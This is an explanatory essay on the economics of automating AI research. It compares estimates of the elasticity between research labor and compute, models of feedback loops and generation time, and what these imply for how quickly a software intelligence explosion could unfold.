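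Eth and Davidson had similar doubts in their earlier Forethought report. Finding ways around a shortage of compute takes effort that a company with more chips could put into other work. Past researchers may also have benefited from growth in hardware, because each new scale offered easy improvements that nobody had looked for yet. With fixed hardware, that source would disappear. They therefore lowered their rough estimate of the returns to research from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2. Since progress accelerates only if the returns are above 1, the correction made acceleration much less certain.

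### Working backward from the speed ceiling

Davidson relies most on the last two of his reasons, the variety of routes and the speed ceiling. He asks how much faster an AI company's algorithms would improve if trillions of the most intelligent AI researchers possible joined it today and its compute stayed fixed. He then looks for the values of σ that give a believable answer. The third column shows the ceilings in his Forethought note, which gives labor and compute equal weight. The fourth uses the same formula but puts two thirds of the weight on compute, a rough figure based on the model training costs discussed earlier.

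| ρ | σ | Ceiling with equal weights | Ceiling with two thirds of the weight on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 2.3 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 | 15 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 58 |

Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and a ceiling below 30 somewhat implausible. With equal weights, these ceilings correspond to ρ values of about −0.3 and −0.2, so he concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He had heard that economists' estimates run from −1.2 to −0.15, so nearly all of them fall outside his range.

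The result depends on the weights. If compute has two thirds of the weight, a ρ of −0.2 gives a ceiling below 10, which Davidson would reject. He would have to move σ even closer to 1 or accept a lower ceiling. He also derived his σ from his belief in a high ceiling, so it is not independent evidence for one, and the argument depends on his reasons for that belief.

Davidson draws his reasons from the kinds of savings listed above and from conversations with AI researchers about them. He argues that an estimate from manufacturing should exaggerate the bottleneck in AI, because a washing-machine factory has no equivalent of a small-scale experiment and would gain much less from optimizing every step.

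*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) gives separate support with a thought experiment comparing three companies with the same total compute.

| Company | Working time | Researchers and engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | One week | 800, none better than today's median |
| Normal | One year | 4,000, with today's mix of ability |
| Automated | 50 years | 200,000, all world-class |

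The automated company represents one whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they fit 50 years of work into one. Greenblatt guesses that the normal company would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything the slow company achieved. The step from the normal company to the automated one is about as large, so he expects it to speed up progress at least tenfold too, with a best guess of about twentyfold. Anyone who thinks the slow company would make far less progress than the normal one, but that the automated one would gain little, has to explain why extra labor stops helping at almost exactly today's level.

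Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several possible reasons why losing research labor might hurt AI progress more than gaining it helps. AI companies may have settled on a balance of labor and compute that has this effect. Wheat, for example, needs both land and water, so a farm with a hundredth of the water would grow much less wheat, but one with 100 times as much would hardly grow more. A few excellent researchers may also matter more than the quality of the rest, in which case making everyone excellent would add little. Greenblatt doubts that such effects are large, since compute for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without making either input useless.

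A skeptic can instead accept a low ceiling, which Davidson considers a viable position. The best argument for it may be that experiments take time. If each experiment depends on the result of the one before, even a million researchers have to wait for each run to finish. Davidson considered a formula in which extra research effort brings less and less near the ceiling, making even a tenfold speed-up very hard to reach. He rejected it because, in other sciences, it would imply that adding researchers and equipment becomes pointless beyond some level, which he says has never happened. But no science has ever had its labor multiplied by 1,000 with its equipment unchanged. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill consider the data and assumptions behind the debate weaker than most people realize.

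### The abacus argument

In a comment on Davidson's note, Greenblatt objected to how both sides had used the CES formula. He imagined a world where AI companies have today's researchers, but their only computer is a man with an abacus. An economist in that world could apply the same formula, with the same low σ, and conclude that modern chips would speed up AI progress only about fourfold. That conclusion is absurd, but because the formula treats labor and compute alike, skeptics use the same reasoning when they conclude that abundant labor would speed up progress only modestly.

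Davidson answered that the economist would have used the wrong weights. In the abacus world, another researcher would be worth almost nothing and a little more compute would be worth a great deal, so nearly all the weight should go on compute. The formula then allows an enormous gain from modern chips. Real AI companies spend heavily on both researchers and chips, which suggests that neither is a hard bottleneck yet and that equal weights are roughly right.

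Greenblatt also made the argument with real history. He estimated that in the 13 years to 2025, the compute available for AI experiments grew about 100-million-fold, while labor in leading AI research grew 1,000-fold or perhaps 10,000-fold. Compute per researcher therefore rose at least 10,000-fold. If labor and compute have equal weights today and σ is 0.7, the CES formula implies that doubling the number of researchers at the start of the period would have sped up progress by only about 1%. At σ = 0.83 the figure is 9%, and at σ = 1 it is 41%. A skeptic who prefers 0.7 has to believe that extra researchers were almost worthless then and became valuable only as compute grew.

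If σ is below 1, the share of company spending that goes to compute should fall as chips get cheaper relative to researchers. Greenblatt thought this clearly had not happened.

Davidson called the historical argument compelling and said it had moved him further toward a ρ above −0.2. But he noted that the argument is weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments instead of total compute. The number of such experiments has changed little, and he guessed that it had fallen slightly in a decade. He estimated that research labor had grown about tenfold, after allowing for duplicated work and a falling average level of ability. A tenfold change in the ratio of the two inputs is too small to make either one useless, even at a σ of about 0.7. The budgets also fit the view that near-frontier experiments are the scarce input, since a company has to keep spending more on compute to run the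 same number of them.

Greenblatt suggested that a low ceiling could also be defended by dropping the formula's symmetry. More compute might always speed up progress, while labor could multiply the result only up to some fixed limit, perhaps because an experiment's design can be improved only so far. He found this somewhat plausible, but it oddly implies that if labor and compute kept growing together, extra labor would eventually add nothing.

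### How far and how fast progress could go

In practice, the effect of a σ slightly below 1 depends on how much labor grows. The table shows research effort as a multiple of today's, with compute fixed and labor and compute weighted equally.

| Research labor | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.91 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.7 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 10 |
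| 1,000 times | 4.5 | 10 | 18 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 5.0 | 20 | 66 | 316 |

Davidson's preferred range covers the last three columns. In his Forethought note, he says that the differences within this range are small until labor has grown about 100,000 times, and that compute bottlenecks are therefore unlikely to stop an acceleration in its early stages. The table only partly supports this, because at 1,000 times the labor, research effort is already three times as high at σ = 1 as at σ = 0.83.

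He estimates a 10–40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, effective training compute will rise at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware. Effective compute is the amount of computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so the whole gain would have to come from software. If algorithmic efficiency normally triples each year, a 100,000-fold gain is about ten and a half years of progress, and research would have to run at more than ten times its recent speed. At σ = 0.7 this is impossible, because research can speed up at most fivefold. At σ = 0.83 it would take about 1,000 times today's labor, not counting the extra labor needed as new ideas become harder to find.

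Davidson returned to the question with Houlden in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (August 2025). Their model starts when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labor by 900. Compute then stays fixed. They drew values for the main quantities at random from ranges they considered reasonable and simulated what followed.

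| Quantity | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 |
| Returns to research | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits | 6 to 16 factors of ten | 11 |

The estimate of the initial speed-up rests on researcher surveys, a list of specific savings and a simple formula, most of which gave figures between 5 and 28. Davidson and Houlden estimated the room left for improvement by comparing AI with human learning. They guessed that training the first such AI system would take about 10,000 times as many calculations as a human brain performs by adulthood, and that human learning is itself far from the best possible. They call much of this guesswork. In the model, the returns to research fall steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. At the median values, progress therefore accelerates for only the first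 sixth of the way to those limits, measured in factors of ten, and then slows.

Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from compute, so three years of AI progress through software alone requires six years' worth of software progress. They estimated a chance of about 60% that the AI systems would achieve at least three years of AI progress within one year, and about 20% that they would achieve at least ten. A version in which AI takes over research gradually, with more favorable assumptions about returns and limits, raised the chance of ten years to 32%. Because effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, Davidson's earlier threshold of a 100,000-fold increase equals five years of progress. The August model puts the probability of reaching that threshold between 18% and 57%, which overlaps with his earlier estimate of 10–40%.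 Greenblatt was a little more optimistic in his debate on the Dwarkesh Podcast, giving a median estimate of four or five years of AI progress in a single year.

The August results do not test the compute objection, because the model sets σ at 1. That assumption matters most for the initial speed-up. To get six years of software progress in one year, software must improve six times as fast on average. Davidson and Houlden draw the initial speed-up from a range of 2 to 32, with every doubling equally likely, so about 60% of their draws start above 6. That share is almost the same as their headline probability of three years' progress, which suggests that the probability depends mainly on the initial speed-up.

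Their simple formula for that jump gives a 15-fold speed-up from 900 times the labor, after a penalty for researchers who duplicate each other's work. If σ is 0.83, at the lower end of Davidson's range, the speed-up falls to 7.5-fold, which is still enough for three years of AI progress in one year if the pace holds. If σ is 0.7, the value Erdil and Barnett use, it falls to about 4-fold, enough for two years of progress in one.

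## The case that the strength of feedback matters more than one elasticity

The two positions so far disagree mainly about σ. A third group of researchers, most of them economists, thinks that σ alone does not determine whether AI progress will accelerate. The elasticity describes how a company's labor and compute combine to produce research in a single period. Whether progress accelerates depends on how much that period's discoveries add to research in later periods.

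Suppose labor and compute are strong complements, with σ at 0.5 and equal weights, and a company's research labor grows tenfold while its compute stays fixed. Research effort rises only 1.8-fold. Suppose the company then discovers algorithms that let the same chips run twice as many experiments and twice as many AI researchers. Effort doubles to 3.6 times its original level, and it would double at any σ.

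### When complementarity matters

As noted earlier, if better algorithms raise the numbers of AI researchers and useful experiments in the same proportion, the condition for explosive growth is φ + λ > 1, which does not depend on σ. But running AI researchers is inference, while many experiments are training runs, and a technique that reduces the compute needed for one may do little for the other. A more realistic model gives each its own efficiency and its own φ. The table shows what happens in that model if compute is fixed and both values of φ are below 1.

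| Is φ + λ above 1? | σ below 1 | σ above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| For both kinds of efficiency | Explosive | Explosive |
| For only one | Not explosive | Explosive |
| For neither | Not explosive | Not explosive |

If the inputs are complements (σ below 1), the slower-growing one ends up limiting research, so both kinds of efficiency must improve fast enough. If they are substitutes (σ above 1), the faster-growing one can sustain research by itself. Whether σ is above or below 1 therefore changes the outcome only in the middle row.

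Complementarity does not stop an acceleration unless one input lags behind. The bottleneck argument requires that input to be useful experiments, which would lag if researchers need near-frontier experiments. A company could pause training more capable models and use its better algorithms to run each experiment with less compute, but it would learn less about the models it wants to build next.

### Adding up several feedback loops

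At σ = 1, neither input sets a hard limit, and the loops reinforce each other. This example again uses λ = 0.8 and equal weights, with φ at 0.4 for the efficiency of AI labor and 0.1 for the efficiency of experiments. The table shows how much faster each kind of efficiency improves after a 1% gain in either one.

| | After a 1% gain in experiment efficiency | After a 1% gain in AI-labor efficiency |
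|---|---|---|
| Experiment efficiency improves faster by | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| AI-labor efficiency improves faster by | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Either kind of efficiency would accelerate by itself only if a 1% gain sped up its own improvement by more than 1%. The figures are 0.5% for experiment efficiency and 0.8% for AI-labor efficiency, so neither accelerates alone, but together they do. Suppose experiment efficiency rises by 1% and AI-labor efficiency by 1.44%. Experiment efficiency then improves 1.08% faster (0.5 + 0.4 × 1.44) and AI-labor efficiency improves 1.55% faster (0.4 + 0.8 × 1.44). Each speed-up is 1.08 times the gain in the same efficiency. This number is the largest eigenvalue of the table, treated as a matrix, and growth accelerates when it is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1.

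The same example belongs in the middle row of the earlier table, because φ + λ is 1.2 for AI labor but 0.9 for experiments. If σ were 0.7 instead of 1, the slower improvement in experiments would eventually stop the acceleration.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to a network of sectors that covers the whole economy. Research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. For example, better AI software can help design better chips, and better chips run more AI. Higher output also pays for more research and more computers, which creates an economic loop. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, which again means the largest eigenvalue is above 1.

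In an economy without AI workers, this is hard to achieve. Output can buy more machines, but it cannot buy more people, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. Once AI does some of the work, the economy can also invest in additional AI workers, and returns diminish more slowly. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers, give several results from the model:

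- If AI automated the same share of tasks in every sector, 13% would be enough for explosive growth.
- Automating 8% of tasks would double long-run growth, so the effect increases steeply near the threshold.
- Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring explosive growth closer as automating a task in producing final goods, because returns in hardware research have diminished more slowly.
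- Just above the threshold, output might still take many decades to run away.

In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to theoretically infinite output within six years.

These figures do not rebut the bottleneck argument, because the calculations set σ between tasks to 1, where there is no ceiling. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and consider bottlenecks important to the economics of AI.

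Their answer is that growth can still be explosive with σ below 1 if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. In the task models described earlier, unlimited machine labor raises output to a ceiling set by the tasks that people still do. If h is the share of tasks that only people can do, and people move to those tasks as machines take over the others, the ceiling is proportional to

h^(−1/(1 − σ))

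Each time automation halves the remaining human share, h, the ceiling rises 2.7-fold at σ = 0.3, 4-fold at σ = 0.5 and 10-fold at σ = 0.7. Output can keep accelerating as long as the ceiling rises fast enough, but if automation stalls, the ceiling stops rising. The elasticity still matters because it determines how fast automation has to be. At σ = 0.3, raising the ceiling 10-fold takes between two and three halvings of h, compared with one at σ = 0.7.

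### How much research one more point of capability must add

Cunningham and colleagues look for a condition that AI companies could check with their own data. They follow an improvement in algorithms around the loop. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort improves the algorithms again. If each step is strong enough, the result is a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labor, compute or other outside inputs. The condition is

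returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from Epoch AI that combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research | About 1 | Algorithmic efficiency and research effort each roughly tripled every year |
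| Response of research effort to capability | Unknown | The condition requires at least 0.15, or 15% more research effort per index point |
| Response of capability to algorithmic efficiency | About 6.5 | Models' index scores compared with the compute used to train them |

The 15% follows from the other two numbers, since 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is about 1. A response of 6.5 means that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If each point adds 15% to research effort, 4.5 points roughly double it. With returns to research of 1, twice the effort is just enough for the next doubling of efficiency to take as long as the last. If effort more than doubled, the next doubling of efficiency would come sooner.

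Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

To see whether recent progress comes close, Cunningham and colleagues compare two dates. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey published with another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds less than 50% to research effort, and the product of the three factors is a little under 0.6.

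The true average was probably lower than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains, and faster engineers speed up only the part of research that depends on labor. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If productivity grew 1.2-fold over the first eight points and the rest of the fourfold gain came over the last eight, each later point added about 16%, roughly the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to be increasing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

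The threshold depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate cited earlier, and research effort still triples, the returns to research are about 2.1. The threshold then falls to about 7% per point, and the rough figure of 9% is enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. If efficiency grows only 1.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to about 42%. The 6.5 is the best measured of the three numbers, but it assumes that better algorithms raise capability in the same way as extra training compute. That assumption would be wrong if many of them help only at large scale.

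Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the missing number from budgets. An older comparison of training and inference compute implies that one more index point is worth about as much as running 15–30% more AI researchers. Multiplying that figure by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers gives the response of research effort to capability. For that response to reach 15%, a company would have to spend half of its research budget on running AI researchers if the figure is 30%, and all of it if the figure is 15%. No company publishes this share, but it is probably still well below half.

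In a note published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the link from AI capability to algorithmic progress the most uncertain. They think an acceleration could fade for several reasons, including a shortage of data or experiments, but that none of the evidence is strong enough to rule out a long and rapid one.

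### New tasks and cheaper work on old ones

A single measure of AI labor treats many weak researchers as equal to a few strong ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because no number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, which is how much work AI gets out of each unit of inference compute on those tasks.

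Research tasks are complements in his model, so AI needs both. The table uses his formula to show research effort as a multiple of what the human researchers would achieve alone. The elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is set at 0.5, chosen here to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | AI labor equal to the human workforce | AI labor 100 times the human workforce |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do 50% of tasks | 2 | 4 |
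| AI can do 95% of tasks | 2 | 87 |

If AI can do only half of the tasks, a hundredfold increase in AI labor only doubles research effort, because people still have to do the other half (the Baumol effect). If AI learns to do 95% of tasks but its labor does not grow, effort does not rise in this example, because the same amount of AI labor is spread over more tasks. Research speeds up dramatically only when AI labor and the share of tasks AI can do both increase.

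Tadepalli derives a condition for each kind of progress, assuming that compute and the number of human researchers stay fixed. Both must hold for a self-sustaining acceleration:

- **Efficiency returns**, the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, must be above 1.
- **Capability returns** must also be above 1. To calculate them, Tadepalli takes the rate at which the share of human-only tasks shrinks and divides it by (1 − σ) times the growth rate of research effort.

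The slower of the two determines the long-run outcome. The second condition includes σ because, in the ceiling formula above, each reduction in the human-only share raises the ceiling by more when tasks are easier to substitute.

His central estimate of efficiency returns is 1.07, based on efficiency improving about 2.5-fold a year while the staff of leading AI companies, his measure of research effort, grows about 2.4-fold. The 2.5-fold figure averages four estimates that disagree widely. At one end, the inference compute needed for a given score on a test of graduate-level science falls about 3.2-fold a year. At the other, a study that counted only improvements that work equally well at every scale found efficiency gains of about 9% a year.

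Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's "time horizon". An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates from the distribution of task lengths in METR's test suite that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He counts only the 46% of time horizon growth that he attributes to better software, and excludes the part that came from more training compute. With σ set at 0.61, he gets capability returns of 3.45.

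That looks well above 1, but the 60% is based on only 15 tasks that take people more than four hours. If Tadepalli includes tasks longer than one hour, the same method gives about 30%, and capability returns fall to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks.

To combine the uncertainties, he drew all the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published estimates.

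| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an acceleration, because the data are poor and describe past AI development. He is more confident that efficiency is usually the weaker side, as it was in 80% of draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, compared with only 2% for knowing σ.

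The figure is 2% because a low σ changes the outcome only when the data on capability are also unfavorable. Efficiency returns, which usually decide the outcome, do not depend on σ. Capability returns do, but with the other inputs at their central values they would still be about 1.35 at σ = 0, where tasks cannot replace one another.

Compute bottlenecks may still matter, because this σ measures substitution between research tasks, and between the AI and human labor that perform them. Davidson and the skeptics disagree about substitution between research labor and experiment compute, which Tadepalli's model leaves out, as he notes. If research also needed a fixed number of large experiments, and labor could not easily replace them, research effort would hit a ceiling even if both returns in his model were far above 1.

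### The time each round of improvement takes

In equations like the law of motion, every discovery feeds back into research immediately. In practice, a company first has to test the idea, train a new model and put it to work. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one cycle of this loop the generation time and argues that economic models neglect it.

Suppose each generation takes three months, roughly the time it takes to train a new leading model. The first generation doubles an AI system's abilities, the second multiplies them by four, the third by eight and the fourth by 16. After a year, they have grown about 1,000-fold, and they remain finite after any number of years. Ord shows that progress can become infinite in finite time only if the generation time shrinks toward zero. He expects any period of faster-than-exponential progress to end once companies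 can no longer shorten that time.

He also finds that the usual equations exaggerate how easily growth runs away. If the rate of improvement is proportional to a power of A, any power above 1, even 1.01, makes A infinite in finite time. Other plausible formulas, such as a rate proportional to A × log A, give growth that keeps accelerating but never becomes infinite. The "singularity within six years" and similar results therefore depend partly on a convenient choice of formula. Few researchers believe progress would literally become infinite, but the choice also affects how fast the models predict progress will be shortly before the predicted singularity.

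Fixed compute can also slow progress through the generation time. With the same chips, a company can shorten a training run only by using less compute for it. It can use a gain in algorithmic efficiency to finish the run faster or to train a more capable model, but it cannot use the whole gain for both.

### How a scarce input weakens the feedback

People who expect bottlenecks can accept this arithmetic and still predict that progress will slow. They argue that feedback weakens as AI labor grows and experiments remain scarce, because each further gain in AI labor adds less to research. Benjamin Jones (2025) treats the strength of bottlenecks as one of three things that determine how much AI can speed up research, along with the share of tasks AI performs and its productivity at them.

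Cunningham and colleagues agree that this can happen. The middle factor in their condition, the response of research effort to capability, falls as experiment compute becomes the bottleneck, and σ determines how quickly. The table illustrates the size of the effect, using the CES formula to calculate how much 1% more labor adds to research effort, with compute fixed and equal weights at the start.

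| Research labor | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.91 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 10 times | 0.27% | 0.39% | 0.44% | 0.50% |
| 100 times | 0.12% | 0.28% | 0.39% | 0.50% |
| 1,000 times | 0.05% | 0.20% | 0.33% | 0.50% |

Suppose the product of the three factors starts at 1.5, well above the threshold of 1, and nothing else changes. It drops below 1 once research labor has grown about 5-fold at σ = 0.7, 32-fold at σ = 0.83 and 1,000-fold at σ = 0.91. The initial strength of the feedback determines whether an acceleration begins, and σ strongly affects how long it lasts. A measurement taken before labor becomes abundant, such as the 9% per index point, cannot show how quickly the feedback will weaken.

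The same effect could arise if AI improves some processes more than others. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which AI research improves only one of the two processes needed to train a model. If the processes use equal amounts of compute and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, training as a whole becomes only 1.8 times as efficient. However much that process improves, the overall gain cannot exceed a factor of two. They expect this unevenness to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI learns to improve the other process too.

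A METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe provides some direct evidence of quickly diminishing returns. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements for longer, at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' results come from a single run on one small task, and they may reflect the limits of those agents more than a shortage of compute.

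The feedback can also grow stronger, because more capable models can take on research tasks that earlier ones could not. This makes research effort respond more strongly to capability, even as scarcity weakens that response. The decline in the table also assumes that the number of useful experiments stays fixed, and it would be smaller if better algorithms also reduced the physical inputs each experiment needs.

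## Why the quoted elasticities measure different things

Values of σ in the debate about AI progress run from about zero to 2.58. Much of this spread comes from the choice of inputs rather than from disagreement about AI research. An elasticity of substitution is specific to two inputs, the output they jointly produce, and the time companies have to adjust, so σ can change if any of these does.

Skeptics most often quote 0.7, the elasticity of substitution between capital (machines and buildings) and labor in US factories. That value comes from Oberfield and Raval's 2014 working paper, *Micro Data and Macro Technology*. The published version (2021) gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7. Another common value, 0.61, measures how easily tasks replace one another across the whole economy. Tadepalli takes it from *GATE*, by Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025), which presents Epoch AI's model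 of AI automation and economic growth.

| Two inputs | Output | Time span | Typical σ | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital and labor in US manufacturing | Manufactured goods | Long run, with existing technology | 0.5–0.7 | Oberfield and Raval; Erdil and Barnett |
| Capital and labor in whole economies | All goods and services | Varies by study | 0.3–1.6 | Jones and Tonetti, who favor the low end |
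| Tasks in growth models | All goods and services, or research | Usually decades | 0.5–0.67 | *GATE*; Tadepalli |
| Research labor and total research compute | AI research | Recent history of four companies | 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu |
| Research labor and near-frontier experiments | AI research | Recent history of four companies | About 0 | Whitfill and Wu |
| Human and AI research labor | AI research | Not specified | No estimate exists | Tadepalli, who borrows 0.61 |
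| Goods in consumption | Benefit to consumers | Long run | About 1 between industries, 3–7 within one | Oberfield and Raval |

### Factories, economies and tasks

Oberfield and Raval used census data on more than 180,000 factories to compare areas of the United States with different wages. They estimated that σ was roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for individual factories. At σ = 0.4, a factory that pays 10% higher wages uses more machinery per worker, but its spending on capital falls by about 6% relative to its spending on labor.

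The elasticity for manufacturing as a whole is higher because customers also respond to wage changes. When wages rise, factories that use little labor can undercut those that use a lot, so customers shift their purchases toward them. Oberfield and Raval attribute about a third of all substitution to this shift. The nearest equivalent in an AI company would be a move from research projects that need many chips to ones that need few.

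Estimates for whole economies vary much more. Oberfield and Raval list 0.84 for the United States, 1.25 from a comparison of countries, and 1.3 to 1.6 from the economist Thomas Piketty. The average in the review that Jones and Tonetti rely on is 0.3. One reason for the spread is that technology changes along with prices. Economists using US data over time got a σ of 1 when they assumed that new technology favored neither capital nor labor, and 0.5 to 0.9 when they allowed it to favor one of them. Data on inputs and output over time cannot show which assumption is right.

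The same difficulty arises with AI companies. If chips get cheaper and a company spends a growing share of its budget on them, labor and compute could be substitutes. But they could also be complements, if new algorithms have made compute more useful relative to labor.

Growth models usually require a σ between tasks, which nobody observes directly. Tadepalli lists three models of AI and growth that use 0.5, 0.61 and 0.67, and notes that all three values are based on estimates for capital and labor. Their closeness to 0.7 therefore does not independently confirm that figure.

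*GATE* shows how one model can contain several elasticities:

- Between tasks, σ is 0.61, with a range of 0.17 to 0.83.
- Between physical capital and all the tasks together, σ is exactly 1.
- Within a task that AI can do, human and AI workers are perfect substitutes, so σ is infinite.

None of these elasticities measures substitution between research labor and compute. The model makes software progress depend on total research spending and does not divide that spending between researchers and chips.

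*GATE* also lets users choose whether displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks. If AI supplies unlimited labor for half of all tasks and σ is 0.61, the combined output of all tasks can rise 5.9-fold if displaced workers can move, but only 3.0-fold if they cannot.

The Baumol effect requires the elasticity of substitution between goods in consumption (σ) to be below 1. Oberfield and Raval found values of around 1 between manufacturing industries, which implies little or no Baumol effect among them. Products within the same industry replace each other much more easily, with values of 3 to 7. Neither figure measures how readily people would replace nursing or teaching with manufactured goods.

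### Elasticity of substitution and output elasticity

People also confuse σ with the output elasticity, which is the percentage gain in output from 1% more of one input. With constant returns to scale, a cost-minimizing company's output elasticity for an input equals that input's share of its costs.

Suppose a company spends 60% of its research budget on compute and 40% on labor. If the last dollar spent on compute produced more research than the last dollar spent on labor, the company would move money into compute until the two were equal. At that point, 1% more compute costs 60% as much as 1% more of both inputs, so it adds 60% as much research, and the output elasticity of compute is 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if the company has not minimized its costs, its spending shares still reflect what it believes each input is worth.

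The output elasticity describes the effect of a small change from today's mix of inputs, while σ describes how the value of each input changes as that mix changes. The table compares two companies that each spend half their budget on research labor and half on compute. Research effort starts at 1, and compute is fixed.

| | Company with σ = 0.5 | Company with σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in research effort from 1% more labor | 0.5% | 0.5% |
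| Effort with 2 times the labor | 1.33 | 1.40 |
| Effort with 100 times the labor | 2.0 | 7.5 |
| Ceiling with unlimited labor | 2 | 512 |

The two companies have identical budgets today, but one has a ceiling 256 times as high as the other's. This difference would show up in their budgets only as the mix of inputs changed. If labor grew tenfold and each input were still paid its marginal contribution to research, labor's share of costs would fall from 50% to 9% in the first company, but only to 44% in the second. Estimating σ therefore requires data from times or places with different prices.

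### Why σ rises with time to adjust

Davidson's Forethought note cites Charles Jones's explanation that companies eventually invent production methods suited to a new mix of inputs. Here is an illustration with three research methods. Each needs labor and compute in fixed proportions, and the company has one unit of compute.

| Method | Labor per result | Compute per result | Results with 1 unit of labor | Results with 16 | Results with 256 |
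|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Careful design | 4 | 1/4 | 0.25 | 4 | 4 |
| Very careful design | 16 | 1/16 | 0.06 | 1 | 16 |

With today's method, extra labor is useless, so σ is zero. But if the company can choose the best method for each amount of labor, its results rise from 1 to 4 to 16 as labor grows from 1 to 16 to 256. Results then equal the square root of labor, as in the CES formula with σ = 1 and equal weights. The long-run σ is high only because the other methods exist. If nobody can invent the most labor-intensive one, the company gets at most 4 results however much labor it has.

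Oberfield and Raval measured how much difference adjustment makes in factories. The last column shows the speed ceiling implied by each σ when the two inputs are weighted equally.

| What has time to change | σ | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| One factory's mix of inputs, at first | 0.21 | 1.2 |
| One factory's mix of inputs, after full adjustment | 0.34 | 1.4 |
| The mix in all factories, and which factories get the orders | 0.5–0.7 | 2–5 |
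| The technology available to every factory | Between the row above and 1 | Higher, with none at σ = 1 |

The last row comes from a theoretical model, not a measurement. In that model, new technology can bring σ closer to 1 but never above it, so it cannot turn complements into substitutes.

Davidson objects that most estimates of σ cover too short a period. This objection applies only weakly to the factory estimate of 0.7, because wage differences between areas of the United States last for decades, which gave the factories plenty of time to adapt. However, the estimate leaves out technology that companies would invent in response to a nationwide change.

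### At a thousand times today's ratio

Tadepalli's model of human and AI research labor shows how the CES formula's assumption of a constant σ can fail. The table shows research effort as a multiple of what the human workforce would achieve alone, assuming AI can do 80% of research tasks and σ between tasks is 0.61.

| AI labor, relative to the human workforce | Research effort |
|---|---|
| Equal | 2 |
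| 4 times | 5 |
| 40 times | 22 |
| 400 times | 46 |
| Unlimited | 62 |

While AI labor is scarce, people still do some of the tasks that AI could do. An extra AI worker frees a person for other work, so it adds exactly as much as an extra person would. Once AI labor reaches four times the human workforce, people do only the 20% of tasks that AI cannot do, and more AI labor no longer frees anyone. From that point, human and AI labor are complements with a σ of 0.61.

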